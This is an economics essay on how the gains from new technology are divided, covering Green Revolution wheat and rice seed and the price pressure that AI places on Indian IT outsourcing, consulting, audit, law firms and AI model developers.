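A traditional wheat or rice plant that gets a lot of nitrogen grows tall and tends to fall over before harvest. Breeders shortened the stalk so that the plant stayed upright and put more of its growth into grain. *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001) traces the new wheat to a programme the Rockefeller Foundation began in Mexico in 1943 under the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The programme acquired short-stalked breeding material in 1953. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines did the same work for rice, and farmers could get high-yielding varieties of both crops by the mid-1960s.

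Hayami and Ruttan (1984) explain in *The Green Revolution* that the new rice responded poorly to fertiliser without a controlled water supply and needed more weeding because weeds easily shaded the short plants.

Fertiliser was easier to get than irrigated land. In India, a kilogram of nitrogen cost as much as 4 kilograms of milled rice in 1955–57 and 2.9 kilograms in 1963–65, but yields barely changed because the old varieties couldn't use much of it. After the new varieties spread, yields rose from 1.5 to 1.9 tonnes a hectare, and nitrogen still cost 2.8 kilograms of rice in 1975–77. If fertiliser had been scarce, its makers could have raised the price as demand grew. Irrigated land was much harder to add, so its owners were better placed to gain.

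Hayami and Ruttan argue that the public sector took on breeding because most Asian farms were too small to recover the cost of research. Private seed companies would have struggled to recover it too, because farmers can replant wheat and rice from their own harvest. Evenson and Gollin counted more than 8,000 new varieties of 11 food crops released between 1965 and 1998. Private firms bred less than 5 per cent of them, and only in maize, sorghum and millet, where a company can sell hybrids.

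Adoption figures give little support to critics' usual argument that the rich would benefit. As *New Rice Technology and Income Distribution* (Kikuchi and Hayami, 1982) sets it out, large commercial farmers would monopolise the technology because they had better information and easier access to money. In three districts of Pakistan in 1969–70, however, the new wheat covered 72.5 per cent of the wheat land on farms under 12.5 acres and 78.6 per cent on farms over 50 acres. Tenants had planted as large a share of their wheat land with it as owners had. An international study of 36 Asian rice villages found a significant gap between large and small farms in only one, a village in Andhra Pradesh where landholding was very unequal. Across the 36 villages, large farms got tractors before small ones did.

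### Food prices without the new varieties

Evenson and Gollin estimated the effect of plant breeding on food prices by comparing the actual world of 1999 with a simulated one. Their model covers 18 farm products and 37 countries or groups of countries, and finds the prices at which supply and demand balance. In the simulation, plant breeding had added nothing to developing countries' productivity since 1965, while rich countries' farms improved as they really did. A harsher version also removed a quarter of developing countries' other productivity gains, on the assumption that some of those gains depended on the new seed.

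Without the high-yielding varieties, food crops would have cost 35 to 66 per cent more. Actual prices were therefore 26 to 40 per cent lower, so a grower who sold his crop needed a cost saving of about that size to break even. Evenson and Gollin concluded in their later article, *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, that farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than their prices.

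Without the Green Revolution, developing countries would have grown less food on more land. Farmers in rich countries would have grown more and exported some of it, which is the main reason the simulated price rise isn't larger. The Green Revolution must therefore have reduced American and European growers' sales and the prices they received. Calorie supplies in developing countries would have been much smaller, and the share of young children who were malnourished would have been 6 to 8 percentage points higher, or 32 to 42 million more children.

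A second simulation removed only the international institutes and assumed that national programmes would have bred 25 to 50 per cent more varieties to make up for them. The gains were then about 60 per cent as large. Both simulations depend on the share of yield growth credited to seed, which is hard to separate from the effects of the fertiliser and irrigation that farmers added at the same time.

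*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates the effect of the new varieties on whole economies from differences in when, and by how much, countries could benefit from them, rather than by simulating the food market. The varieties raised yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. A ten-year delay would have left income per head in the developing world 17 per cent lower in 2010 and its population 223 million larger. Cheaper grain alone can't explain an effect that large. The paper also found gains from land, labour and capital moving to new uses, which a model of one industry, like the one used earlier for rents and crop prices, leaves out. The 17 per cent is an average, though, so we can't tell from it which groups received the gains.

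### Rice in Colombia

Colombian farmers grew rice on both irrigated land and unirrigated upland, which makes it possible to see winners and losers within one country. In 1970 irrigated farms harvested about 4.9 tonnes a hectare and upland farms about 1.6. Breeders had developed the new varieties for irrigated fields, where their share of the area rose from almost nothing in 1966 to 99 per cent in 1974.

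Scobie and Posada (1976), in *The Impact of High-Yielding Rice Varieties in Latin America*, estimated the effect on each group. Because Colombia traded very little rice, they assumed that Colombians would eat all of the larger harvest, and they put the elasticity of demand at 0.449. Between 1965–69 and 1970–74, the inflation-adjusted farm price fell by 28 per cent and the cost of growing a tonne fell by 30 per cent. Buyers therefore got nearly all of the saving and the average grower ended up roughly where he had started, which is very close to Cochrane's treadmill.

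Upland growers could not catch up because the new seed didn't suit their land. Their costs stayed the same while the price fell by 400 pesos a tonne, so at their yields they lost about 650 pesos a year on each hectare of rice they sold. Upland rice fell from half of Colombia's crop in 1966 to 9 per cent in 1975. Much of that change came from growth in the irrigated crop, but upland growers also cut their area by 29 per cent between 1969 and 1974. Buyers gained what upland growers lost on each tonne they still sold, so that part of the buyers' benefit was only a transfer.

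Poor households gained most, because rice was the country's largest single source of calories. These are the yearly net gains for some of the income groups in the study, after subtracting each group's share of the cost of the research:

| Household income, pesos a year | Gain, pesos a year | Gain as share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6,000 | 385 | 12.8% |
| 6,001–12,000 | 642 | 7.1% |
| 12,001–18,000 | 530 | 3.5% |
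| 36,001–48,000 | 342 | 0.8% |
| Over 84,000 | 135 | 0.1% |

The poorer half of households received 14 per cent of the country's income and more than 60 per cent of the gains. The published article, *The Impact of Technical Change on Income Distribution* (Scobie and Posada, 1978), likewise found that the poorest households received a disproportionate share of the gains. Small upland growers were also poor, and they lost a larger share of their income than any other group of producers, but they hardly affect the totals because there were only about 6,000 of them in 1970.

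Scobie and Posada also found that irrigated growers earned less than they would have without the new rice. This result is less secure. It compares them with growers in a hypothetical Colombia where a growing population competed for a smaller harvest and paid high prices for it. It also depends on the model's assumption that the seed tends to save most on the tonnes that cost most to grow. As with hybrid corn, that assumption makes growers lose when demand is inelastic.

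Many Colombians suspected that the rice mills had kept part of the saving. Between 1965–67 and 1972–74 the shop price rose from 2.36 to 2.95 times the farm price, a 25 per cent increase. Some increase was likely even with perfect competition, because cheap rice costs as much per tonne to mill and transport as expensive rice. Scobie and Posada calculated that competitive mills would have produced a rise of 12 per cent. They attributed the rest to a cycle in which millers built too much capacity every five or six years, cut their margins to win business, and then raised them again as demand caught up. The explanation is plausible, because the margin had followed this pattern for two decades, starting well before the new rice arrived. The gap between farm and shop prices, in pesos, was about the same in the early 1970s as in the late 1960s.

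### Farmers who eat their own crop

A family that eats most of its own rice loses little when the price falls, and it keeps the whole cost saving on the rice it eats. Hayami and Herdt (1977) built this into a supply and demand model in *Market Price Effects of Technological Change on Income Distribution in Semisubsistence Agriculture*. They found that when supply grows faster than demand, small farmers can gain as much as large ones or more, even if the large farms adopt more of the technology.

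Alauddin and Tisdell (1986), in *Market Analysis, Technical Change and Income Distribution in Semi-Subsistence Agriculture*, applied the model to Bangladesh. In one case, the new seed raises the amount farmers supply at any price by 20 per cent, the elasticity of demand is 0.25 and the elasticity of supply is 0.3. A small farmer who sells a fifth of his crop then gains 8.1 per cent of the crop's original value, while a large farmer who sells four fifths loses 13.7 per cent. Large farms still lose and small farms still gain when the seed raises supply by 30 per cent on large farms and only 12 per cent on small ones.

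Their formulas are approximations that exaggerate changes this large. Calculated exactly with the same elasticities, the price falls 28 per cent, the small farmer gains 5.6 per cent and the large one loses 11.3 per cent. A farmer gains if he sells less than about 40 per cent of his crop.

This is an exception to the treadmill, which Cochrane described for American farmers who sold nearly everything they grew, but it has limits. Alauddin and Tisdell point out that the model ignores who owns the irrigation and who can get credit. They also point out that labour's share of the income from rice fell in Bangladesh even though the total paid for labour rose. The model also leaves out the landless, who buy their food and depend on wages.

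### Open and closed markets

The large farmer's loss comes entirely from the fall in price. If Bangladesh had been free to trade rice at a world price that its own harvest couldn't move, the same seed would have given a very different result:

| | Closed market | Open market, fixed world price |
|---|---|---|
| Small farmer, sells 20% of crop | +5.6% of crop value | +15.4% of crop value |
| Large farmer, sells 80% of crop | –11.3% of crop value | +15.4% of crop value |
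| Town family, spends half its income on rice | +14% of income | 0 |

Trade policy can therefore determine whether large farms or town families get most of the surplus. In Colombia, tariffs that protected manufacturers kept the peso overvalued, which discouraged rice exports by making Colombian rice expensive abroad. By 1974 the domestic price had fallen so far that exporting looked profitable despite the exchange rate. Scobie and Posada expected that if Colombia became a regular exporter, later gains would go to its growers and to foreign buyers. Since nearly 70 per cent of the crop came from irrigated farms of more than 50 hectares, regular exporting would have moved money from poor households to some of the country's largest farms.

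Quizon and Binswanger's *Modeling the impact of agricultural growth and government policy on income distribution in India* uses a model of the economy that tracks food prices, rural wages and farm profits together. The early gains went to better-off rural households, and the division of gains between sellers and buyers of food later changed with trade policy. Imports probably explain much of this. While a country is importing grain, a bigger harvest can replace imports without lowering the price, so growers keep the saving. When there are no more imports to replace and the government limits exports, the extra grain has to be sold at home, at a lower price.

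A drop in the elasticity of demand that growers face can explain this reversal, but the treadmill argument can't, because a falling price is one of its assumptions.

### Rents and wages in the villages

Hayami and Ruttan expected early adopters' profits to disappear as high-yielding seed spread, because crop prices would fall and input prices would rise. If only a few regions or large farmers adopted it, they would keep their profits or spend them bidding up the price of land, and landless people would get neither cheaper food nor higher wages. This prediction combines both versions of Cochrane's argument.

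Land's share of farm income rose in India between 1960–61 and 1970–71, and many critics blamed the new varieties. Hayami and Ruttan, drawing on Hayami's research with Masao Kikuchi in Asian villages, pointed instead to the farm workforce in South and Southeast Asia, which was growing by 1 to 2.5 per cent a year while farmland grew by 1 per cent or less. If the workforce grows by 2.5 per cent a year and farmland by 1 per cent, the number of workers per hectare rises by a third in twenty years. More workers on the same land push wages down and rents up, whatever seed they plant, so a rise in rents after 1965 doesn't show that landowners captured the gain from the varieties.

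They argued that the new seed worked against this trend, because it let farmers get more from each hectare by using more labour. Figures from rice farms in Laguna, a province near Manila, illustrate the point, although they cover a single area:

| | 1966 | 1970 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms growing new varieties | 0% | 76% | 94% |
| Farms using tractors | 26% | 71% | 90% |
| Yield, tonnes per hectare | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
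| Days of work per hectare, preparing land | 18.7 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| Days of work per hectare, weeding | 13.8 | 17.8 | 31.3 |
| Days of work per hectare, all tasks | 88.1 | 92.9 | 106.4 |

Tractors halved the work of preparing the land, but weeding and other crop care added more days than the tractors removed. NC State University's *Distribution Effects of Technical Change* (2017) attributes the extra demand for labour mainly to harvesting and threshing, but in Laguna those tasks took the same number of days in 1975 as in 1966. Overall, a hectare needed 21 per cent more labour and produced 40 per cent more rice, so each tonne took about 14 per cent less labour. Workers gained employment because the land stayed in rice. If inelastic demand had forced growers to take much of it out of rice, as in the earlier example of a seed that lowers rents, employment could have fallen.

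More work per hectare doesn't guarantee higher pay, because a growing workforce can fill the jobs at the old wage. Hayami and Ruttan cite an early study of North India that found no significant effect on the demand for farm labour. They also cite a later study by the economist Deepak Lal, which found that real wages rose in Punjab and nearby areas, where the seed had spread widely, but stayed flat or fell in other parts of the country. The difference in timing fits their argument that the demand for labour affects wages only after adoption is widespread. But Punjab was also a richer state with more irrigation, so there could be other causes.

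Unlike the tomato harvester, the new rice and wheat generally increased the demand for farm workers. Neither version of the treadmill explains much about this difference. The effect on workers depends on whether the tool replaces labour or land, and on how fast the workforce is growing.

### Regions that could not adopt

In the 1960s and 1970s, plant breeders tried to save time in sub-Saharan Africa by bringing in varieties from Asia and Latin America. Except for wheat, these varieties did badly in African conditions, and farmers mostly ignored them. Suitable varieties arrived only in the 1980s, when breeders began working with local plants. According to Evenson and Gollin, breeding raised Asian farm productivity by about 1 per cent a year in the 1970s and 1980s, and African productivity by a quarter as much. They compare African farmers to those in Alabama, who faced falling corn prices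 while they waited for suitable hybrids.

Access to the new varieties also differed within countries. Evenson and Gollin report that the first generation of short rice would have suited only about 35 per cent of India's rice land. Later varieties, with resistance to local pests and diseases, raised that to more than 80 per cent. Until those varieties arrived, growers on the remaining land faced any fall in price that adopters caused.

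How much a region loses depends on what it grows and sells. African farmers who grew cassava or millet suffered less than overall food prices suggest, because breeders had made little progress with those crops anywhere and their prices would have been much the same without the Green Revolution. In remote districts, local prices may also follow national prices only loosely. Some people in these regions buy more food than they sell, so cheaper grain helps them.

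Workers can also move between regions. *Modern rice technology and regional wage differentials in the Philippines* (1990) addresses the fear that wages in favourable rice areas would rise faster than those in unfavourable ones, and argues that the outcome depends on how labour markets adjust between regions. When the new rice raises the demand for labour in an irrigated district, people from dry districts move there to work. This limits the wage rise in the irrigated district and raises wages in the dry districts, where fewer people are left looking for the same jobs. Cristina David and Keijiro Otsuka, who compared Asian rice-growing areas in 1994, found that migration had spread the wage gains to places that couldn't grow the new varieties.

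Because land can't move, the owner of a dry field has to accept a lower price for its crop. He may also have to pay more for labour, since his workers can now earn more elsewhere. Both changes reduce the rent the field can earn. When a family works its own dry land, the value of its labour rises while the value of its field falls, but it earns the higher wage only if somebody goes away to work.

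## Outsourcing, consulting and audit firms that use AI

India's IT outsourcing companies resemble Cochrane's wheat farmers more closely than most businesses that use AI. They write, test and maintain software for banks, retailers and manufacturers abroad. Several large firms offer much the same service, and all of them can buy the same AI models. The main difference is that a wheat farmer takes the day's market price, whereas an outsourcing firm agrees a price with each client that lasts several years. Prices therefore fall one contract at a time, and a client can ask for a share of the savings from AI before the firm has earned anything extra from it.

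### Price cuts in Indian outsourcing

India's IT services industry earns about $315 billion a year and has traditionally billed by the hour. Sandeep Kalra, who runs the mid-sized firm Persistent Systems, said clients were demanding the same work faster and for 25 to 30 per cent less, according to *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts*, an August 2026 Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle.

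In HCLTech's *Q4 & Annual FY'26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), chief executive C. Vijayakumar estimated that a $100 million deal would now be worth perhaps $80 million. K Krithivasan, chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services, said in TCS's *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that in most places the company passes on a gain of 10 to 15 per cent to clients, spread over the life of the contract.

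The yearly estimates sound much smaller. Vijayakumar said that about 40 per cent of the industry's work, such as software maintenance and customer support, could shrink by 3 to 5 per cent a year for a few years. He estimated the effect on HCLTech's own revenue at 2 to 3 per cent. The broker Kotak assumes prices will fall by 3.5 per cent, according to The Tribune's *IT services growth to stay range-bound at 3 per cent*. Nomura, a bank, expects AI price cuts to take 3 to 4 per cent off revenue in the year to March 2027, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026).

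Clients can demand 30 per cent off while revenue falls by only 3 per cent a year, because only some contracts come up for renewal each year and clients already got discounts before AI. Nomura puts the old renewal discounts at 15 to 25 per cent and clients' savings with AI at 25 to 40 per cent, which is 10 to 15 points more. If contracts last four years, a quarter of them renew each year. If all the savings reach clients as lower prices, the extra discount cuts yearly revenue by 2.5 to 3.75 per cent. An analyst on the HCLTech call suggested that AI had changed little, since renewals had long cut prices by 10 to 15 per cent. Vijayakumar replied that his estimate came on top of those cuts.

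Infosys (2026) told investors in July that clients always bring up savings from AI at renewal and sometimes mid-contract. The discussion starts when AI developers make progress, or when clients believe they have. So firms like Infosys may never get the early profit that the first tomato growers to use harvesting machines enjoyed for a season or two.

Infosys also said that its prices were still rising overall, though by less than it had planned. This can be consistent with the other evidence, because the price of an engineer's hour can rise while the price of the whole job falls, if the job takes fewer hours.

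Most of the large firms have adopted AI and the price is falling, so the industry is well into Cochrane's cycle. Kotak observes that every firm now bids "at the same productivity benchmarks", so no firm can earn an early adopter's profit. Nomura thinks the pressure could ease within two to three quarters, because much of the business has already had one round of cuts. That forecast holds only if the next round is smaller, and better models could make it larger.

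### Profit on a cheaper contract

Outsourcing firms report their profit as a percentage of revenue, which can make it look as though they have kept more of the gain than they have. Suppose that a contract brings in $100 million and costs $80 million to deliver, and that AI cuts the cost by a fifth, to $64 million. The provider's profit then depends on the new price:

| New price | Provider's profit | Profit as share of price |
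|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $36 million | 36% |
| $84 million | $20 million | 24% |
| $80 million | $16 million | 20% |
| $75 million | $11 million | 15% |

At a price of $84 million, the client gets the whole saving and the provider's profit is unchanged, so its margin rises from 20 to 24 per cent. At $80 million the margin stays at 20 per cent, but the provider's profit falls by a fifth. Kotak describes a price cut matched by staff cuts as margin neutral, which is true only of the percentage. The firm would need 25 per cent more contracts of the same size to earn its old profit at $80 million each. Vijayakumar said that HCLTech now needs at least 25 to 30 per cent more effort to sign the same value of new deals.

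So far, margins have moved little. HCLTech's margin, excluding restructuring costs, fell 0.4 points to 17.9 per cent in the year to March 2026. TCS's fell 1.3 points to 24 per cent in the following quarter, which the company blamed on annual wage rises. Infosys's rose slightly to 21.1 per cent, but would have fallen without the 0.7 points added by a weaker rupee.

Exchange rates affect these firms' results because they earn mostly dollars and euros and pay many of their staff in rupees. TCS's revenue in April to June was 13.9 per cent higher than a year earlier in rupees but only 2.7 per cent higher in dollars, because the rupee had lost about a tenth of its value against the dollar. Kotak thinks the rupee's fall has hidden some of the damage from lower prices.

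The rupee's fall also affects how to read the latest profits. *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that Infosys's profit in rupees was 6.2 per cent higher in July to September than a year earlier. If the rupee had fallen by as much as in the previous quarter, that was a drop of about 4 per cent in dollars. *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21% YoY, narrows FY27 revenue guidance* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that HCLTech's profit rose by 21.2 per cent in rupees and that the company raised the bottom of its revenue growth forecast from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent. On the same assumption, its profit grew by about 9 per cent in dollars. One firm can evidently still outperform another while both are cutting prices.

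### Mid-sized rivals and risky bids

Revenue at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech grew by 1 to 3 per cent in April to June 2026. Among mid-sized firms, Persistent grew by 16 per cent and Coforge by a third. Deccan Chronicle explains that the biggest companies used to win contracts partly because they had so many employees, and that headcount matters less as AI automates more of the work. A small firm can buy as much AI as it needs, which makes AI more like seed than like the tomato harvester in this respect.

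Mid-sized firms also have less revenue at risk in old contracts. If a client's $100 million contract is renewed at $80 million, the existing provider loses $20 million of revenue, but a newcomer that wins it gains $80 million. Kotak's *IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026) similarly finds that the largest firms bear most of the pressure. Unlike Cochrane's laggards, a large outsourcing firm can adopt AI everywhere and still lose revenue. Its smaller rivals may have won work by passing the saving on to clients, so their growth doesn't show that they keep it.

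Some firms cut prices before their costs have fallen. Mohit Joshi, chief executive of Tech Mahindra, said that some rivals were guaranteeing prices that assumed productivity gains of 70 to 80 per cent over five to seven years, despite rising chip costs. He called some of their behaviour "irrational". The most optimistic bidder wins the contract, and if the gains don't arrive, it bears the loss while the client keeps the low price.

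Infosys said it had refused deals on such terms. HCLTech turned down contracts that would have added at least $1 billion to its $9.3 billion in bookings for the year. A firm can stay off the treadmill this way for a while, but it will grow more slowly.

### Contracts that share the saving

A provider that bills by the hour earns half as much when it does a job in half the time, so it has little reason to use AI well. If it charges a fixed price, it keeps the whole saving until the contract ends. Clients and providers are now trying arrangements between the two. Cognizant and the German manufacturer Daimler Truck agreed in February 2026 to split the savings from AI, according to people who know the terms. HCLTech accepted a contract with the utility E.ON that pays it nothing in the first year, with later payments tied to efficiency gains and business results. At TCS, payment now depends on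 results in about 80 per cent of contracts for finance, human resources and similar services.

A contract that splits the savings between provider and client sets the client's share in writing instead of leaving it to the market. It also gives the provider a reason to look for savings. In HCLTech's *AI will reshape IT services, but margins and growth can improve*, Vijayakumar argues that contracts based on results carry slightly more risk and higher rewards, so margins should improve. That is plausible while a contract lasts. When it ends, rivals can base their bids on the lower cost, and the provider will probably lose much of its share of the savings unless it can do something they can't. Contracts are also getting shorter, so rivals can bid sooner.

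### Work that clients take back

Clients also use AI to do the work themselves. Outsourcing executives told Reuters that they were losing some tasks entirely this way. The client gains whether it pays less for a service or stops buying it, but the provider keeps some profit only if it keeps the work.

Clients can also use AI to do the work themselves. Cochrane's cycle has no such step, since few people who buy bread would grow their own wheat. This option limits what a provider can charge even when it has no competitors. If a bank can run its own software support with AI for $70 million, no outsourcing firm can charge it much more than that, just as farmers' option to keep using the old seed limited what a seed company could charge for the new one.

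The industry's figures rarely separate the two losses. Vijayakumar's estimate that exposed services could shrink by 3 to 5 per cent a year covers both. Infosys says like-for-like comparisons are often difficult, because a client that gets a lower price may also change the contract's scope or add other work.

Krithivasan said that extra work usually makes up for the savings TCS passes on to clients. Clients would have to buy 25 per cent more work to fully offset a 20 per cent price cut. TCS cut more than 12,000 jobs in 2025, but its workforce grew to about 594,000 in April to June 2026. The investment firm CLSA expects AI work to outweigh the lost revenue by the financial year 2030, according to webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026). For now, growth of 1 to 3 per cent suggests that the large firms are roughly keeping pace, though wars, tariffs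 and cautious clients have also held growth down.

Clients have money to spend on technology. Kotak cites forecasts by Gartner, a research firm, that total technology spending will grow by 13.4 per cent in 2026 and spending on IT services by only 4.2 per cent. Spending on chips, AI models and software accounts for much of the difference.

### Consulting

In consulting, lost work is easier to see than lower prices. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026), a Financial Times report from August, gives several examples. The drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb is ending contracts with firms that monitored its cyber security, because AI now does much of that work. Commerzbank uses AI to analyse old computer systems within days, which sometimes took outside firms months. Bayer has 30 AI agents coding and testing in its overhaul of a business system, and wants to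 use far fewer consultants.

Clients are also pressing for lower fees, but the report has no figures for what they now pay per project. UniCredit's spending on consultants fell by 24 per cent in the first half of the year, and Société Générale's fell by 9 per cent. Each bank may have paid less for the same advice or bought less of it, and the figures don't show how much AI contributed to the fall.

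Source Global, a research firm, however, estimates that clients will spend $420 billion on technology consultants in 2026, up 8 per cent on 2025. That growth would count against the view that AI will shrink the industry, but firms could still be doing more work for lower fees. If fees per project fell by 10 per cent, an 8 per cent rise in spending would mean 20 per cent more work.

Some of the growth comes from AI itself, because companies want advice on choosing tools, defending against new security threats and training staff. Better seed only makes wheat cheaper to grow, but AI both makes old consulting work cheaper and creates demand for new work. Consultants may therefore escape the worst of the cycle while their clients are still learning to use AI, though that period could be limited. In Source Global's survey, 55 per cent of clients of the Big Four accounting and advisory firms (Deloitte,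 EY, KPMG and PwC) planned to use them more over the next year, down from 80 per cent a year earlier.

Consulting firms have adopted labour-saving methods before. Aiman Ezzat, who runs Capgemini, said he would need three or four times as many people if the company still worked as it did 20 years ago. He accepts that prices for IT consulting keep falling, but he laughed at a claim by the software company SAP that its planned changes would cut the cost of outside consultants by up to half. Ezzat has an obvious interest in playing down those savings, as SAP does in promoting them.

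### Audit

A company can do its own market research but can't audit its own accounts, so any loss that AI causes to audit firms should appear mainly in their fees. Lower fees wouldn't bring in many more audits, because the law determines which companies need one. If competition pushed fees down, audit firms would be in a similar position to Cochrane's farmers, who also faced inelastic demand.

In the best-known case, one accounting firm was the client of another. KPMG International told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, that the auditor should be using AI to work more efficiently and should charge less. Accounting Today's *AI driving firms, clients to revisit pricing models* reports that KPMG threatened to find a new auditor. The fee fell 14 per cent, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025. AI may account for only part of the cut, because The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass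 on AI cost savings* (2026) reports that KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton already knew the business well. KPMG is also one of the few clients that know from their own work what an audit costs.

Audit fees had generally been rising. The *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, puts the average fee for banks, insurers, listed companies and similar bodies at £1 million in 2024, 7 per cent more than in 2023. Those figures predate KPMG's discount, so they can't show whether other clients have since won similar ones. At most, audit prices have begun to fall, with KPMG's discount as the one clear case.

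A partner at the accounting firm RSM, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Efficiency Gains Push Accounting Firms to Reimagine Pricing* (2026), said tax reports that take 20 hours might take 10 with AI, and asked whether the saving should be "all margin for me" or a price cut for the client. At $170 an hour, the median rate in a 2025 survey of mostly small American firms, a 20-hour report costs $3,400. If AI halves the time and the firm keeps billing by the hour, the price falls to $1,700 and the client gets the whole saving. If the firm charges a fixed $3,400, it earns $340 for each hour worked. RSM expects to cut prices for some services and not for others.

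Switching from hourly to fixed fees may let accounting firms keep the savings from AI, although they often present the switch as a benefit to clients. Competition can still lower the fixed fee later, but clients who no longer see the hours will find it harder to know how large a discount to ask for.

### Why American law firms raised their rates

Large American law firms also use AI, and they raised their rates by more than 10 per cent in 2025, according to Wells Fargo data reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* (2026). Revenue at the 200 largest firms grew by about 13 per cent on average and expenses by 10.2 per cent, so profits grew faster than revenue. These figures suggest that the firms billed slightly more hours than the year before, even though AI was saving their lawyers time.

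A client's bill can fall even when the hourly rate rises. If AI cuts a $10,000 job from ten hours to eight and the rate rises by 10 per cent, the client pays $8,800. The ethics committee of the Texas bar said in 2025 that lawyers who bill by the hour can't charge for time that AI saves. The opinion doesn't stop them from raising their rates or filling the time with other work. Norton Rose Fulbright, a large international firm, says that savings go to the client, but it also expects its lawyers to spend the recovered time on more valuable work, on the same case or for other clients. It's unclear whether any client is getting smaller bills.

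The cost of the tools uses up little of the gain. One law firm's technology chief estimated that they cost $50 to $350 per lawyer each month. At the top of that range, the tools cost $4,200 a year, which a lawyer charging $700 an hour bills in six hours.

Reputation is probably law firms' strongest protection. A company with a billion dollars at stake in a lawsuit can't easily judge a lawyer's work in advance, and a bad lawyer could cost it far more than a cheaper one would save, so it won't switch firms for a 10 per cent discount. But reputation doesn't protect work that clients can check for themselves. Several executives told the Financial Times that ChatGPT or Claude could produce market research almost as good as that of McKinsey or Boston Consulting Group.

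Regulation protects law firms from outside competitors, since only licensed lawyers can represent a client in court. It does less to protect licensed firms from each other. Auditors also need a licence, but KPMG still got a discount from its auditor by threatening to hire a different one.

Prices may also be slow to adjust. The law firm figures are for 2025, and in April 2026 Vijayakumar said that very little of AI's effect on prices had reached HCLTech's published results, so outsourcing would hardly have shown the treadmill in 2025 either. But slow adjustment would explain only flat rates, and law firms' rates rose by more than 10 per cent, so strong demand for lawyers or the power to set prices must have played a part.

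If reputation matters most, the leading firms should keep raising their rates while prices fall for routine work such as standard contracts, which clients can compare across firms. Routine work would also be the easiest for a company's own lawyers to take over. Norton Rose says a growing number of its clients are already building their own AI tools.

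## Companies that sell AI models

The outsourcing firms, consultants and lawyers that use AI buy it from a handful of developers, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI, now SpaceXAI (Grok). Owners of patented seed took more than half of the surplus they shared with corn and soybean farmers. Like them, AI developers pay for their own research, but so far they have found it much harder to stop customers from switching to a rival.

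### Consumers who pay for AI

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) tracks the card payments of 174 million American consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. In the final month, only 2.9 per cent paid any of the four AI developers studied. The share paying OpenAI was 2.4 per cent and the share paying Anthropic was 0.5 per cent, and nearly all of these customers were on basic plans costing $30 a month or less.

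Subscribers leave easily. Depending on the company, 20 to 45 per cent were still paying a year later, a lower share than for many other subscriptions. Switching rose whenever a developer released a major new model. Many people pay for two services at once, but that has become less common as the services have come to do the same things.

Low retention doesn't prove that developers compete hard, because someone who cancels may just go back to the free version. So Egan and colleagues built a statistical model of which services people choose. A person who subscribes to both ChatGPT and Claude may like AI a lot, or may find each more useful alongside the other. A cheaper ChatGPT would take customers from Anthropic in the first case and bring it customers in the second. The researchers can separate the two explanations because their data follow the same people over time. They find that people differ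 a lot in how much they value AI in general and much less in which company they prefer. People are also very sensitive to price and treat the services as increasingly close substitutes.

Under these conditions, sellers have to pass on their savings. If only one in ten people who left ChatGPT over a price rise gave up paying for AI, θ, the measure of market power, would be 0.1, half its value in the law firm example. With linear demand, developers would pass on about 91 per cent of any cost saving common to all of them.

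Egan and colleagues conclude that consumers will capture a large share of the surplus unless one developer pulls well ahead in quality. But the study leaves out business customers, and consumer subscriptions fell from about 75 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 to 60 per cent at the beginning of 2026. They make up only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. The study also leaves out free use, which earns developers money only through advertising. OpenAI began showing advertisements in February, and by August they were bringing in about $1 billion a year, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

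### What businesses pay

Businesses mostly pay by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Ramp, which handles card payments and invoices for other firms, calculates an effective price by dividing what its customers pay by the number of tokens they use. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that this price fell 41 per cent, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in early September. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports a further fall of 21 per cent in a month.

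The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Ramp's customers are mostly American, and a separate Ramp page gives an average of 72 cents for April, which is hard to reconcile with $1.15 in March and a long decline afterwards.

An average price can fall because developers charge less or because customers move to cheaper models. YipitData, a market data company, adds a third cause, prompt caching, which gives customers a discount on text the model has already processed. A price cut transfers money from the developer to the customer for the same service. When a customer moves to a cheaper model, the customer gives up some quality and the developer saves on computing, so less of the surplus shifts to the customer.

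In August, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent, and some companies began steering their staff to cheaper models by default, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. The share of tokens going to frontier models, the developers' strongest, fell from 53 to 45 per cent.

Customers switching to cheaper models seems to explain less than half of the fall in effective prices. Frontier models accounted for about two thirds of spending in September on about 45 per cent of the tokens, so a frontier token cost roughly two and a half times as much as any other. At that ratio, a drop in their share of tokens from 53 to 45 per cent lowers the average price by about 7 per cent. Over roughly the same weeks, Anthropic's effective price fell by 22 per cent and OpenAI's by 38 per cent. The 7 per cent estimate excludes customers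 who moved between two frontier models or two ordinary ones, but those moves seem unlikely to make up the whole difference.

AI companies cut prices again in September. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that two new OpenAI models cost top business customers half as much as the versions they replaced, and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost about 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5. These releases removed much of the price advantage that xAI had promoted when it released a model the day before. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek had raised the price of one model by up to 14 times in August, according to the trade news site Forkast.

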